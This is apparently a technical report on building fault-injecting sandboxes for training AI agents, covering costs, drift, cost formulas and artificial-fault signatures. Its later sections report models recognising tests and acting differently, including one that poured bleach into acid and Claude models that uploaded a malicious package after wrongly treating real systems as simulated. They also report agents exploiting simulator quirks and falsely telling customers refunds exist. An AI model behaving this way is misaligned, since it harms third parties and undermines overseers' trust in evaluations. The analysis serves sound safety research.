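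In synchronous training, the model can't be updated until the slowest rollout has finished. A thirty-second timeout late in that rollout delays the entire job by thirty seconds, so one such timeout per update could waste more than four hours of every GPU's time over 500 updates. In asynchronous training, the GPUs keep working on other rollouts. But trainers limit how many rollouts run at once, and a waiting rollout still counts toward the limit. If that limit is the bottleneck, every timeout reduces the number of rollouts the job completes.

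The loss then depends on how many GPUs the job has per concurrent rollout. The *Arctic-SWE* run had eight GPUs for 252 rollouts, and Amazon's prewarming tests used 16 for 128. In the worst case, where GPU time grows in proportion to slot-hours, the 8,333 slot-hours of timeouts would waste about 265 GPU-hours at the *Arctic-SWE* ratio and 1,040 at Amazon's. At $5 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,300 or $5,200, compared with $808 for the sandboxes.

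Trainers can avoid some of this by running more rollouts at once, since sandboxes cost little to run, but GPU memory limits how many. During a rollout, the software that runs the model usually keeps its calculations for the conversation so far, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each turn. Reflection keeps a rollout's place on the GPU reserved while its tools run. Park and colleagues ran 32 long agent sessions on one GPU. The cache took up as much as 97% of the memory set aside for it, and the GPU typically served only 22 sessions at a time. A session waiting for a timeout may occupy memory that another could use.

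Long waits also make training data stale. Asynchronous trainers discard rollouts that began too many model updates ago, and a group can't be used until its last rollout finishes. In *Arctic-SWE*, uneven scheduling delayed some rollouts so much that whole groups exceeded the limit of four updates. After the team balanced the load, discarded rollouts fell from 27 to 0.8 per update, and the time per update fell from 22 minutes to 11.6. Four updates at that speed take about 46 minutes, so a single thirty-second timeout is harmless. But an agent that hit a sixty-second timeout on each of its 100 permitted turns would take at least 100 minutes, and its whole group could be discarded.

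This is another reason to give all eight rollouts in a group the same fault. If each rollout has a separate one-in-eight chance of a long delay, 66% of groups contain at least one delayed rollout and finish late. If the injector draws once for the whole group, 12.5% of groups finish late, although the same number of rollouts are delayed on average.

### Simulated clocks

A sandbox with its own clock can skip the wait. When the agent's refund request is due to time out, the software moves the clock forward thirty seconds and returns the timeout message at once. The mock service must first carry out anything that would have happened in the meantime. In this sketch, the service receives the request but is slow to save the refund:

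```
refund request arrives, fault = SLOW_REFUND:
    schedule "save refund" for clock + 40 s
    deadline = clock + 30 s
    run all scheduled events due by the deadline, in order
    clock = deadline
    return "timed out after 30 seconds"
```

If the agent lists the refunds immediately, it finds none. If it waits fifteen seconds first, the simulated clock moves forward again, the service saves the refund, and the list shows it. Model turns, like tool calls, should move the clock by a fixed amount. With a real clock, the sandbox would have to wait the full fifteen seconds, and the agent might find the refund only because a busy GPU took ten seconds longer to produce its reply.

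Simulated time works only if every part of the sandbox uses the same clock. The agent's client software normally enforces call timeouts, so it needs the simulated time too. Outside services run on real time and may reject requests with timestamps in the future. A shared application like those in CUA-Sandbox can't easily move its clock ahead for one rollout without affecting the others.

Ordinary programs cause a subtler problem, because moving the clock forward gives them no time to work. Suppose a real database needs ten seconds of processing to add a new refund to its search index. The refund would appear in searches after a real thirty-second wait, but not after the clock jumps thirty seconds, because the database hasn't had time to process it. Timers throughout the sandbox may also go off together, closing connections and ending login sessions. The agent then faces several faults that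 were unplanned and are missing from the log.

An agent that isn't penalized for waiting during training may also learn to pause for ten minutes after every error, which a real customer would notice. Trainers can prevent this by subtracting a little reward for the simulated time the agent uses.

A simulated clock takes little extra code in a small mock payments service that already handles one call at a time. In a sandbox full of real software, adding one could easily take more engineering time than it saves in waiting.

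## What it costs to build the sandboxes and keep them current

Engineering time can easily cost more than the sandboxes, which rent for about ten cents per slot-hour. Engineers build each service once, then add tasks, each with its own starting data, fault plan and verifier. For as long as training uses the sandbox, they also have to update it when the real services change. Published prices range from under $2 to about $300,000 per environment, largely because they cover different parts of this work.

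### What the published prices buy

The most expensive environments are copies of websites that people make by hand. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that vendors hire overseas developers to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and sell each copy for about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. A laboratory pays for a copy once and reuses it for later models.

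Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, collected prices from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. Their $20,000 figure for a copied website comes from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, so it has only one source. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. Exclusive rights multiply a price by four or five. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, so the tasks may cost more than the application. For example, 200 tasks at $500 each cost $100,000, five times the price of a $20,000 website.

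Automated construction is much cheaper. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 programming environments that language models built from public code changes on GitHub. Each environment is a container with a repository, its dependencies and a script that tests the agent's repair. Construction cost about $891,000, or $19.66 per environment, including $19.08 for GPUs. The estimate assumes a ten-day run, although the paper elsewhere gives about two weeks.

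Many of these environments were either too easy or impossible to solve. To find the useful ones, Fu and colleagues had a model attempt every task four times and kept those it solved once or twice. This cost another $576,000 and left roughly 9,000 environments. The whole project therefore cost about $163 per environment kept, eight times the construction price, though this estimate is somewhat high because the $576,000 also paid for attempts on a second collection.

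*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest costs. Its system copies a website without an engineer working on that site. One agent explores the site in a browser, records what each action does and writes a local version. A second agent tests the copy and reports differences, but can't edit the code. The recorded model calls for 84 sites cost $220.62 in total, with a mean of $2.63 and a median of $1.60 per site.

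Xie and colleagues call this total a lower bound, and it is probably well below the real cost. It leaves out some model calls, the machines that ran the browsers, and the development of the system. The recorded calls used 11.2 billion input tokens, so even if the whole total paid for input, the price would be only two cents per million tokens. That seems very low, even though most of the input was cached and therefore cheaper. Only 59 of the 85 sites in the historical records passed the checks, which puts the recorded total at $3.74 per passing site.

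| What the price buys | Price | Tasks it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made website copy | About $20,000 | Up to hundreds | Later changes to the site |
| Good copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | Up to hundreds | Later changes to the product |
| Commercial task | $200–$2,000 | One | Sometimes the environment |
| OpenSWE environment, as built | $19.66 | One | Filtering and salaries |
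| OpenSWE environment, after filtering | About $163 | One | Salaries |
| WebAnything site | $1.60 (median) | About 30 | Task creation, machines, some model calls and salaries |

These prices aren't directly comparable. A vendor's price covers wages and profit, while the automated projects report mainly computing bills. A copied website can be used for many tasks, but each OpenSWE environment is used for only one. The copies also differ in quality. On five sites, WebAnything's copies looked more like the originals than copies people had made with coding agents, but they passed fewer functional tests (19 of 30, compared with 23).

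For the refund agent, a working payments record matters far more than an accurate page layout. WebAnything's builder has access only to what a browser shows, so it can't determine what a real payments service stores when a refund fails halfway. The published prices include no separate figure for adding such faults.

### The price of one more task

Once the services exist, new tasks can be very cheap. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) links generated services that share a type of record, such as a person or a hotel, and creates tasks that need several services at once. Because each task reuses existing data and tools, construction eventually used an average of about 4,000 tokens per candidate task, or six cents at $15 per million tokens. A usable task costs more, because *CrossEnv* keeps a candidate only if its reference solution works again after a reset and an agent succeeds in at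 least two of five attempts.

Cheap additions may also teach the agent less. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much different kinds of variety help, using the formula

L = L∞ + K × D^(−α)

L is the negative logarithm of the agent's success rate on new tasks, so lower is better. D is the number of distinct items of one kind, such as tasks, and L∞ is the part of L that more items can't remove. K is a constant, and α determines how quickly the rest of L shrinks as D grows. Doubling D multiplies the rest of L by 2^(−α).

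| What trainers double | α | Reduction in the removable part |
|---|---|---|
| Separate repositories, applications or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants with different tools, rules or verifiers | 0.28 | 18% |
| Distinct tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Rollouts per task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Starting data within the same environment | 0.07 | 5% |

Adding a thousand more customers with broken lamps would mostly change the starting data. A new kind of fault changes how the service responds to a request, so it is more like a new variant, though He and colleagues didn't test injected faults. If the comparison holds, engineers should spend their time on new faults and new services before generating more customers.

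### Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should pay thousands of dollars for each task. They write for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments and would profit if laboratories agreed. Their argument has four premises:

1. A rollout will soon use about 500,000 tokens, and a group has 64 rollouts. At $15 per million tokens, one training run spends $480 on each task.
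2. Laboratories reuse a task in about five runs, which brings its lifetime compute cost to $2,400.
3. Good tasks and compute depend on each other, so a bad task wastes the compute that a laboratory spends on it.
4. At a fixed budget, buying more tasks means buying worse ones.

They conclude that it makes little sense to spend $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of compute. In August 2025, they predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

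The arithmetic in the first premise is correct, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The $15 is the price customers paid for Grok 4's output. Erdil and colleagues use this price because a laboratory could sell the same computing capacity to customers, but that is reasonable only if customers would buy it. A refund conversation also needs far fewer tokens. With 20,000 tokens per rollout and groups of eight, one run would cost $2.40 per task, and five runs would cost $12.

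The second premise has some support, since laboratories reuse the websites they buy. But tasks can stop being useful sooner than websites do. One person Barber and Denain interviewed suggested replacing a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, and a later model may exceed that rate before it trains on the task.

The third premise is plausible, and the OpenSWE project shows how much filtering can cost when many tasks are unsuitable. But the premise doesn't determine the right price for a task. If a good task costs $5, the laboratory has no reason to pay $2,000 just because the compute is expensive. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, that cheap tasks are poor ones.

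He and colleagues partly test that premise. They put the cost of Agent World Model, the automated pipeline that builds applications from website names, at $4.10 per environment, and the cost of generated tasks at $0.15 to $0.21 each. When half the environments were real and half came from Agent World Model, each generated environment was worth about 0.71 of a real one. Each generated task was worth 0.51 to 0.57 of a real one. At the environment ratio, generating the equivalent of one real environment costs less than $6.

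But generated environments couldn't replace real ones entirely. Once they outnumbered real ones by about nine to one, agents performed 5% worse than with the real ones alone. For generated tasks, the limit was about three to one. A laboratory can therefore supplement expensive environments with cheap ones. If a $20,000 website copy counts as real, adding nine generated environments lowers the average price per environment to about $2,000.

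The experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and far less compute than a frontier lab would, so they don't refute Mechanize's argument for the largest training runs. The prices in Barber and Denain's interviews are mostly below what Mechanize predicted but far above the cost of generated tasks, so some buyers evidently still pay for quality. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

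Careful engineering seems most worthwhile in the parts of a fault-injecting sandbox that many tasks share. A mistake in the payments service or its verifier affects every refund task, so a few days of testing are easy to justify. Once those parts work, a generator can produce the individual customers and fault plans at almost no cost.

### How quickly real services change

A real service keeps changing after engineers have copied it, and the growing difference between the service and the copy is called drift. The payments company may rename a field, lower a rate limit or reword an error message, while the mock service and the recordings keep returning the old responses.

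*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested remotely hosted MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. It also compared successive releases of 515 servers and found that, by the latest release, 22.1% of the original tools had disappeared and 32.5% had changed. Engineers can't always avoid these changes by running an old release, because many old releases no longer work with the software and web addresses they depend on.

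Other data suggest slower change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, for 89 days. Only 11.9% of server records changed within 30 days. Among servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Compounding the daily rate would have predicted 35.8% after 30 days, which is too high because that calculation treats every change as if it affected a different server.

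Bharti's figures cover the registry's records, which can stay the same while the tools change. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions. The two sets of figures therefore measure different things, and neither gives the rate of interface changes at an established payments company, which is probably lower than for a typical MCP server.

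A tool's behavior can also change while its server's version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated recorded tool calls to 16 servers over 77 days. By the end, ten tools appeared to give different results, but the measurement setup had caused three of those differences. The other seven tools had changed, although every server was still reachable and its recorded version was the same. A team that compares old and new responses will get some false alarms like those three.

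The same call can also do different things in different versions of a tool. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of a request to GitHub's MCP server to create a repository that specifies only the repository's name. Version 1.3 creates a public repository, while version 1.4 creates a private one. In another case, one version of a database tool changed records even in read-only mode, while a later version rejected the same call with an error.

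The refund task could break in the same way. Suppose the payments company used to refund the full charge when a request omitted the amount, but now rejects such requests. The old mock would still refund $120, so an agent trained on it might learn to leave out the amount whenever a customer returns a whole order. Those refunds would fail after deployment.

### Keeping a copy up to date

The nightly tests that compare a mock with the payments company's test environment can also detect much of this drift, as long as they ignore timestamps and request IDs. Similarly, Bharti recommends checking registry text whenever it changes and rechecking all of it periodically. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that changed most in the past would find only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

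The nightly tests can't check most failures, so engineers also have to compare the sandbox's error messages with recent ones from the logs of deployed agents.

The repair depends on the technique. With a mock service, an engineer changes the code and reruns its tests. With recordings, the team must re-record the affected calls and any later calls that depended on them. A proxy's rules may need new error messages or field names, and the service behind the proxy needs its own updates. A language model that simulates the service needs a new tool definition, and perhaps new examples if it keeps reproducing the old behavior.

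Automatic construction could make it practical to rebuild a copy instead of repairing it. At WebAnything's mean recorded cost, rebuilding a site every month would cost about $32 a year. Xie and colleagues didn't test this, and some sites block automated visitors. A rebuilt site could also store its records differently, which would break the existing verifiers. Engineers would have to retest every task, which might cost more than rebuilding the site.

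Trainers should keep the same sandbox version throughout a training run and update it between runs. Otherwise, a change in the agent's success rate could come from a sandbox update. Some variation between tasks is still useful, because deployed agents have to cope with changing tools. When Liu and colleagues used a language model to modify tools in ways that resembled real updates, GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Some of the drop may have come from the modified tools being harder to use, but the results suggest that agents should practice reading the current tool definition instead of relying on one they remember.

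### Updating one layer instead of every image

A small change to a program can take a lot of work to distribute if thousands of sandbox images contain that program. On DeepSeek's platform, a sandbox combines a base image containing the operating system, a workspace containing the task's code, and toolkits such as the agent's own software. In one week, the platform's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, and the whole platform used 103 toolkits.

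If every image contained all these parts, upgrading one toolkit could mean rebuilding an image for every workspace that uses it. With N workspaces, upgrading k toolkits would take up to k × N rebuilds, and upgrading m base images would take up to m × N. Huang and colleagues store the parts as separate layers with their own version numbers, so these upgrades take only k or m rebuilds. If all 102,171 container workspaces used the same toolkit, DeepSeek would upgrade it by rebuilding one layer instead of 102,171 images.

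When a sandbox starts, the platform stacks its layers, with the base image at the bottom, the workspace above it and the toolkits above that. A Linux feature called overlayfs makes the stack look like a single set of folders, and an initially empty layer above the toolkits holds any changes the agent makes. Huang and colleagues considered unpacking the parts inside each sandbox instead, but unpacking them in thousands of sandboxes at once slows the machines and can cause startup timeouts. Linking in a shared folder was unsuitable because it hides any existing files at the same location.

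The same design suits fault injection. Engineers could put the mock payments service in one layer and the fault injector, with its error messages, in another. When the payments company changes a field name, they would rebuild only the first layer. The refund tasks gain little from this if they already share one image, but a company that uses the same mock in 10,000 programming tasks would avoid 10,000 rebuilds. It would still have to test the new mock with the old tasks, because a renamed field can still break a verifier.

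### The four techniques compared

None of the studies above prices all four techniques on the same task. The table therefore compares the kind of work each one needs.

| Technique | Building | Upkeep | Cost per tool call | Each new fault type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock service | Days or weeks by hand; a few dollars plus testing if a model writes it | Copy each relevant change into the code | Almost nothing | A hook and a test; the fault can interrupt the service halfway |
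| Intercepting proxy | Low, if a service that engineers can reset already exists | Update the rules and the service behind the proxy | A short delay | One rule, often for many tools; more work if several responses must agree |
| Record-and-replay | The cost of making the real calls | Record affected calls again | Almost nothing for a match; a live call or model call for some misses | Little for a failed lookup; a working service for a lost refund reply |
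| Service virtualization by a language model | A tool definition and perhaps an example | Update the definition and examples | One model call | A short rule or instruction; extra checks if the fault changes the records |

A simulator with hand-written rules costs about as much to build as a mock service, but needs no model call at each step.

### Cost per usable faulty rollout

A cheap sandbox can be expensive if trainers have to discard most of what it produces. The cost of one usable faulty rollout is

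C = [(B + U + F) / N + c] / q

- B is the cost of building the service.
- U is the cost of upkeep over the whole period.
- F is the cost of adding the fault types.
- N is the number of faulty rollouts the trainers run.
- c is the cost of running one of them.
- q is the share that trainers can use, meaning that the fault occurred, the service's later responses agreed with it, and the group provided a training signal.

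The following example compares the costs of a hand-written mock and a language-model simulator that reproduce lost requests and replies in the refund task. All the figures are assumptions, including the engineering rate of $100 an hour.

| Assumption | Mock service | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 80 hours, $8,000 | 8 hours, $800 |
| Six months of upkeep | 5 hours a month, $3,000 | 1 hour a month, $600 |
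| Four fault types | 4 hours each, $1,600 | 1 hour each, $400 |
| Running one rollout | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Usable share | 80% | 40% |

The simulator's usable share is lower because its list of refunds may be wrong. With these figures, the cost per usable faulty rollout is:

| Faulty rollouts run | Mock service | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.70 | $0.83 |
| 45,000 | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.14 | $0.38 |

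The mock becomes cheaper than the simulator after 45,000 faulty rollouts. Training would reach that number after about 88 steps if each step had 2,048 rollouts and two of every eight contained faults.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If a language model writes the mock for $4 and an engineer spends 20 hours testing it, the mock becomes cheaper after about 15,000 faulty rollouts. For a fault that leaves no record to keep consistent, such as a rate limit on a product search, the simulator's usable share might also be 80%, and the simulator would then stay cheaper up to 216,000 faulty rollouts.

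For a lost refund reply, a recording's usable share is near zero. A proxy could be the cheapest choice if a resettable test copy of the payments service already exists. If the proxy took $3,600 of engineering work and had the same running cost and usable share as the mock, it would cost less than the mock or the recording at any number of rollouts. If engineers have to build the service first, the proxy only adds to the cost of the mock.

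The formula leaves out costs that the techniques share, such as the $800 in model fees for sorting bug reports into a fault profile. It also assumes that trainers recognize and discard the unusable rollouts, which is hard when a simulator's false list of refunds looks normal.

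## Fault signatures: whether agents learn to recognize artificial faults

A sandbox can be cheap, repeatable and up to date and still teach bad habits, if its faults differ from real ones in ways the agent can use. A fault signature is any information in what the agent sees that separates injected faults from real ones. A likelihood ratio measures how strong a signature is:

Λ(s) = P(s | injected) / P(s | real)

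Here s is a detail, such as a wait of exactly thirty seconds. If every injected timeout takes exactly that long and 2% of real ones do, Λ is 50. A detail that is equally common in injected and real faults has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help the agent tell them apart. Details the agent never sees don't count, so the header that MCP-Injector adds to altered responses matters only if the agent can read it.

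Signatures can cause two problems. Every planned fault in training is injected, so the agent has no real ones to compare them with, and some of what it learns to do may depend on details that real faults lack. A model that already knows a lot about real software may also notice that a response looks artificial and behave differently as a result.

### Six kinds of signature

| Kind | Example in the refund task | What the agent might learn |
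|---|---|---|
| Wording | Every tool reports a timeout in the same sentence | To check the refunds only after that sentence |
| Timing | Every timeout takes exactly thirty seconds | To treat a slower failure as something else |
| Position | The fault always hits the first tool call | To trust every later response |
| Frequency | One response in five fails | To repeat lookups that worked |
| Contradiction with the service's state | An "invalid argument" error, although the refund exists | To ignore what errors mean |
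| Guaranteed recoverability | Some further call always leads to full reward | To keep trying and never report an outage |

Wording and timing signatures are visible in a single response, and finding a contradiction takes one more lookup. The other signatures appear only across many calls or rollouts, so an engineer who reads error messages one at a time will miss them.

Agents can learn to recognize artificial faults even when the fault types are realistic. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 22 kinds of disturbance, each tied to a GitHub issue or a peer-reviewed study. Six are runtime faults, such as timeouts and rate limits, which always hit the agent's first tool call. This is sensible for a test because every model encounters the error at the same point, but an agent trained on the same schedule could learn that nothing fails after the first call.

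### A 503 that always clears

Suppose that in every faulty rollout, a proxy rejects the agent's first refund request with error 503, "Service unavailable", and lets the second one through. The table shows the reward for three habits, assuming that in a permanent outage the verifier rewards the agent for honestly reporting that the refund has to wait.

| Habit after a 503 | Clears on the first retry | Permanent outage |
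|---|---|---|
| Report the outage at once | 0 | 1 |
| Retry once, then email a confirmation without reading the reply | 1 | 0 |
| Retry, read the reply, and report the outage if the call keeps failing | 1 | 1 |

Training includes only the middle column. It discourages giving up immediately, but it rewards careless and careful retries equally. Which becomes more common depends on the model's tendencies before training and on luck. In a real outage, the careless agent tells the customer that a $40 refund is on its way when none exists.

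The scoring in *AgentRobustBench* has a similar weakness. A model gets full credit for calling the right tool again after the error and none for giving up, even when the error concerns permissions and an unchanged retry would rarely help. Zhou and colleagues kept the runtime faults out of training, so they didn't test whether agents learn this pattern. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on other disturbances, such as typos and misleading tool descriptions, and it still closed about 27% of the runtime-fault gap of an earlier version trained on clean data. They attribute this improvement to more persistent retrying, which raises the score whether or not the model understands the error.

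### The worry in four premises

The case for worrying about signatures can be set out as follows:

1. Injected faults carry signatures.
2. Models can detect them.
3. Training rewards acting on them.
4. The resulting habits do harm when the agent meets real failures.

If any of these is false, trainers can ignore the problem. The evidence for them is very uneven.

### Injected faults carry signatures

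There is little doubt that agents learn to recognize artificial faults. Earlier sections gave several examples, including timeouts that always last thirty seconds and error messages that always mean no refund exists.

Agents can also recognize the sandbox around the fault. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026), agents ran the life-support systems of a simulated lunar base, and their early reports showed which details revealed the simulation. Equipment readings were zero on the first shift because the plant had never run. Timestamps counted up from zero, and two consecutive readings had the same timestamp. The crew had placeholder names. One agent identified the simulation program from its sensor names.

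A refund sandbox can easily have the same flaws, such as a customer called "Test User" or a payments account with no history before today. If its simulated clock moves only when a fault occurs, the agent will also see a frozen clock. These cues appear in both clean and faulty rollouts, so an agent can use them to recognize the sandbox but not to identify which responses are injected.

### Models can detect them

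Models are sensitive to the details that make up fault signatures. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured the effect of wording alone. They replayed tasks up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same saved state with different error messages. The agents could act only through the tasks' own tools. The table gives the share of trials in which they recovered.

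| Message | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
| The cause alone | 82% | 5% |
| The cause, with advice copied from a real server | 45% | 6% |
| The cause, with the name of the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

For the expired login, the copied advice was to run a terminal command. The agents had no terminal, but they had a login tool that would have solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of trials without the advice and 6% with it. For the rate limit, the copied advice was "Wait before retrying." Agents recovered far more often with the vague message than with the accurate cause, presumably because those that didn't know about the limit tried again. The error message's wording hardly mattered when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument.

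The rate limit in this experiment had its own signature, because it enforced no wait and an immediate retry succeeded. That is harmless in a test of error messages, but in training it would reward agents that ignore rate limits.

Where the message appears also matters. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models, varying whether an error stayed in the tool's response or reappeared in a user message, and whether the failed call stayed in the conversation. Removing the failed call made Llama models stop when they should have tried again. Keeping it and adding a note in a new user turn avoided this. Each form included the same guidance, and the tests ran on software that repeats its output exactly, so random sampling can't explain the differences. An injected error with authentic wording can therefore still carry a signature if the sandbox's client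 software puts it somewhere the deployed agent's software would not.

None of this shows that a model can tell an injected fault from a real one. The nearest evidence concerns whole conversations and comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might suspect a test. The task may be suspicious, or the environment may be unrealistic, for instance because tool responses look fake.

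To isolate the effect of the environment, the team took logs of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran the same kinds of tasks in a simulated version, with another language model writing the tool responses. The team then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the task itself could still reveal the test. When the simulated tasks offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model tested rated them as more test-like than the real transcripts.

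A high fault rate can make even an ordinary task, such as a refund, look like a test, because it is unusual for three different services to fail within ten calls.

Newer models seem harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare simulated safety tests with real conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the simulated one as more realistic in 2% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 1%. A model that couldn't tell them apart would score 50%. The tests contained unusual requests as well as simulated tools, so these figures don't separate the effects of the two.

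Models that can spot a simulation when asked don't necessarily think about it while working. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave models ordinary instructions for a robot in scenes with a hidden hazard. In hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, models suspected a test 19% of the time when they gave a single answer and 6% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot step by step. They rarely remarked that the robot's surroundings were simulated, although the camera images weren't photorealistic. This counts against the idea that agents constantly look for signs of a sandbox.

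This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because two of the six models returned almost no reasoning and a third returned only summaries. Habdank shows how much can be missed without the reasoning. After the cues had been fixed, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three written reports across 672 episodes, but they appeared in Grok 4.7's recorded reasoning in 54 of 72 episodes, nearly always on the first shift. They appeared in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in one of 33. The word count is crude, since an agent may use "simulation" in other senses, but the gap between reports and reasoning is too wide to ignore.

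Some models can therefore recognize some simulated environments. These studies didn't test the narrower question of whether models can distinguish one injected 503 error from genuine ones.

### Training rewards acting on them

None of these studies tested this premise directly by training an agent on injected faults with a known signature and then checking how it behaved when the signature was removed.

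The closest evidence involves simulated users. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two customer-service agents while a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. They set the model's sampling temperature to 0.1 for one agent, which makes the customer's phrasing predictable, and to 1.0 for the other, which makes the phrasing varied.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward and earned it sooner. Zeng and colleagues then had a different model, GPT-4.1, play the customer. On retail tasks, the first agent's score with GPT-4.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its score with the original customer stayed high. The agent trained with the varied customer earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's. The team concludes that the first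 agent had learned to exploit one simulator's speech patterns.

The same thing could plausibly happen with faults, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever earned the reward, whether it was a skill or the exploitation of a quirk. But an agent has more to exploit in a customer's phrasing than in a one-line error message. The conclusion also rests on the shape of the score curves, which don't show exactly what the agent exploited.

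Robotics has a comparable problem. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a competitor's account of training a robot to fold clothes, describes a model that learned fine details of how the simulator drew and encoded images. This did no harm in the competition's simulated round, but the real-world round required a lot of artificial variation in the training images. The account is one person's observation, with no controlled comparison.

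A direct test would be fairly cheap. Trainers could write two sets of test faults that differ only in the signature, for example the sandbox's usual timeout message and an unfamiliar one from a real service. They would then measure the success rate S on both sets before and after training:

D = [S_after(with) − S_after(without)] − [S_before(with) − S_before(without)]

The second bracket is needed because wording affects recovery even in models that have never seen the sandbox. Suppose the agent handles 40% of both sets of faults before training, and 85% of those with the signature and 60% of those without it afterwards. D is then 25 percentage points. This is the part of the 45-point improvement that depends on the signature, and the other 20 points also appear on faults without it. The test needs a second set of faults but no extra training run.

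### The habits do harm in real use

A habit tied to a signature is sometimes harmless. An agent that looks up the refunds after every error will do the right thing whether or not it thinks the error is real. The habit does harm only if it is wrong for real faults, like the careless retry, or if it is good but real faults don't trigger it.

Recognizing a test does change behavior in some cases. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The same model once reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that it was supposed to pour bleach into acid, and did so. A refund agent that guesses what a test requires might likewise check for duplicates in the sandbox and skip the check for real customers. No experiment here measured whether training on injected faults creates such habits, so the harm remains an inference.

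### Real failures mistaken for artificial ones

An agent can also make the reverse error and treat a real system as a sandbox. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When the investigators showed individual tool responses from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Adding clearer evidence of this to the original conversation barely changed what the model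 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

A refund agent that has met thousands of planted errors might similarly treat a customer's complaint about a double refund as part of an exercise. The incidents support this fear only loosely, because the prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation, and a refund agent's prompt wouldn't. The company also looked for a cause in its training and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training in sandboxes doesn't automatically produce it.

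The assessment does show that an agent's stated belief about its surroundings is poor evidence. Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation, but later withdrew that interpretation. To find out whether an agent treats injected faults as real, trainers should compare its actions, as the test above would, rather than rely on asking it.

### Real error text

Copying error messages from real services removes most of the clues in the wording that a fault is artificial. Xu and Wu found 3,001 such messages in the source code of 150 popular MCP servers. Searching source code is much faster than waiting for the errors to occur, but a payments company's code is usually private, so engineers still need logs from deployed agents to get its error messages.

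Authentic error messages can also contain bad advice. Of the 3,001 messages, 949 included an instruction on what to do next, and about half of these instructions were right only under conditions the server couldn't check, such as whether the reader has a terminal. For login and credential errors, 62 of 67 instructions were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. An agent that will meet such messages after deployment should train on them uncorrected, because it needs practice in finding its own login tool despite the bad advice. The sandbox must then contain a working login tool, or the agent can't resolve the fault.

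A company can instead remove the advice in deployment. Xu and Wu had a small model delete the advice from each message before the agent read it, and the rate of recovery from the expired login rose from 45% to 82%. Filtering all 949 messages cost nine cents. The sandbox then needs the same filter in the same place, or the cleaned messages become a new difference between training and deployment.

### Varied faults

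Engineers can vary the wording, delay, position and frequency of faults so that no single detail predicts what will work. A language model can write hundreds of versions of a timeout message for very little money, so most of the cost comes from using and checking them. Versions differ in difficulty, as the 59% and 5% for the rate limit show, so all eight rollouts in a group should get the same one. Someone also has to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the meaning, for example by turning a timeout into a statement that the refund failed.

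Training rewards will probably rise more slowly, as they did with *LOGIGEN*'s varied customer, so a team that judges its sandbox by the training curve could easily choose the worse version.

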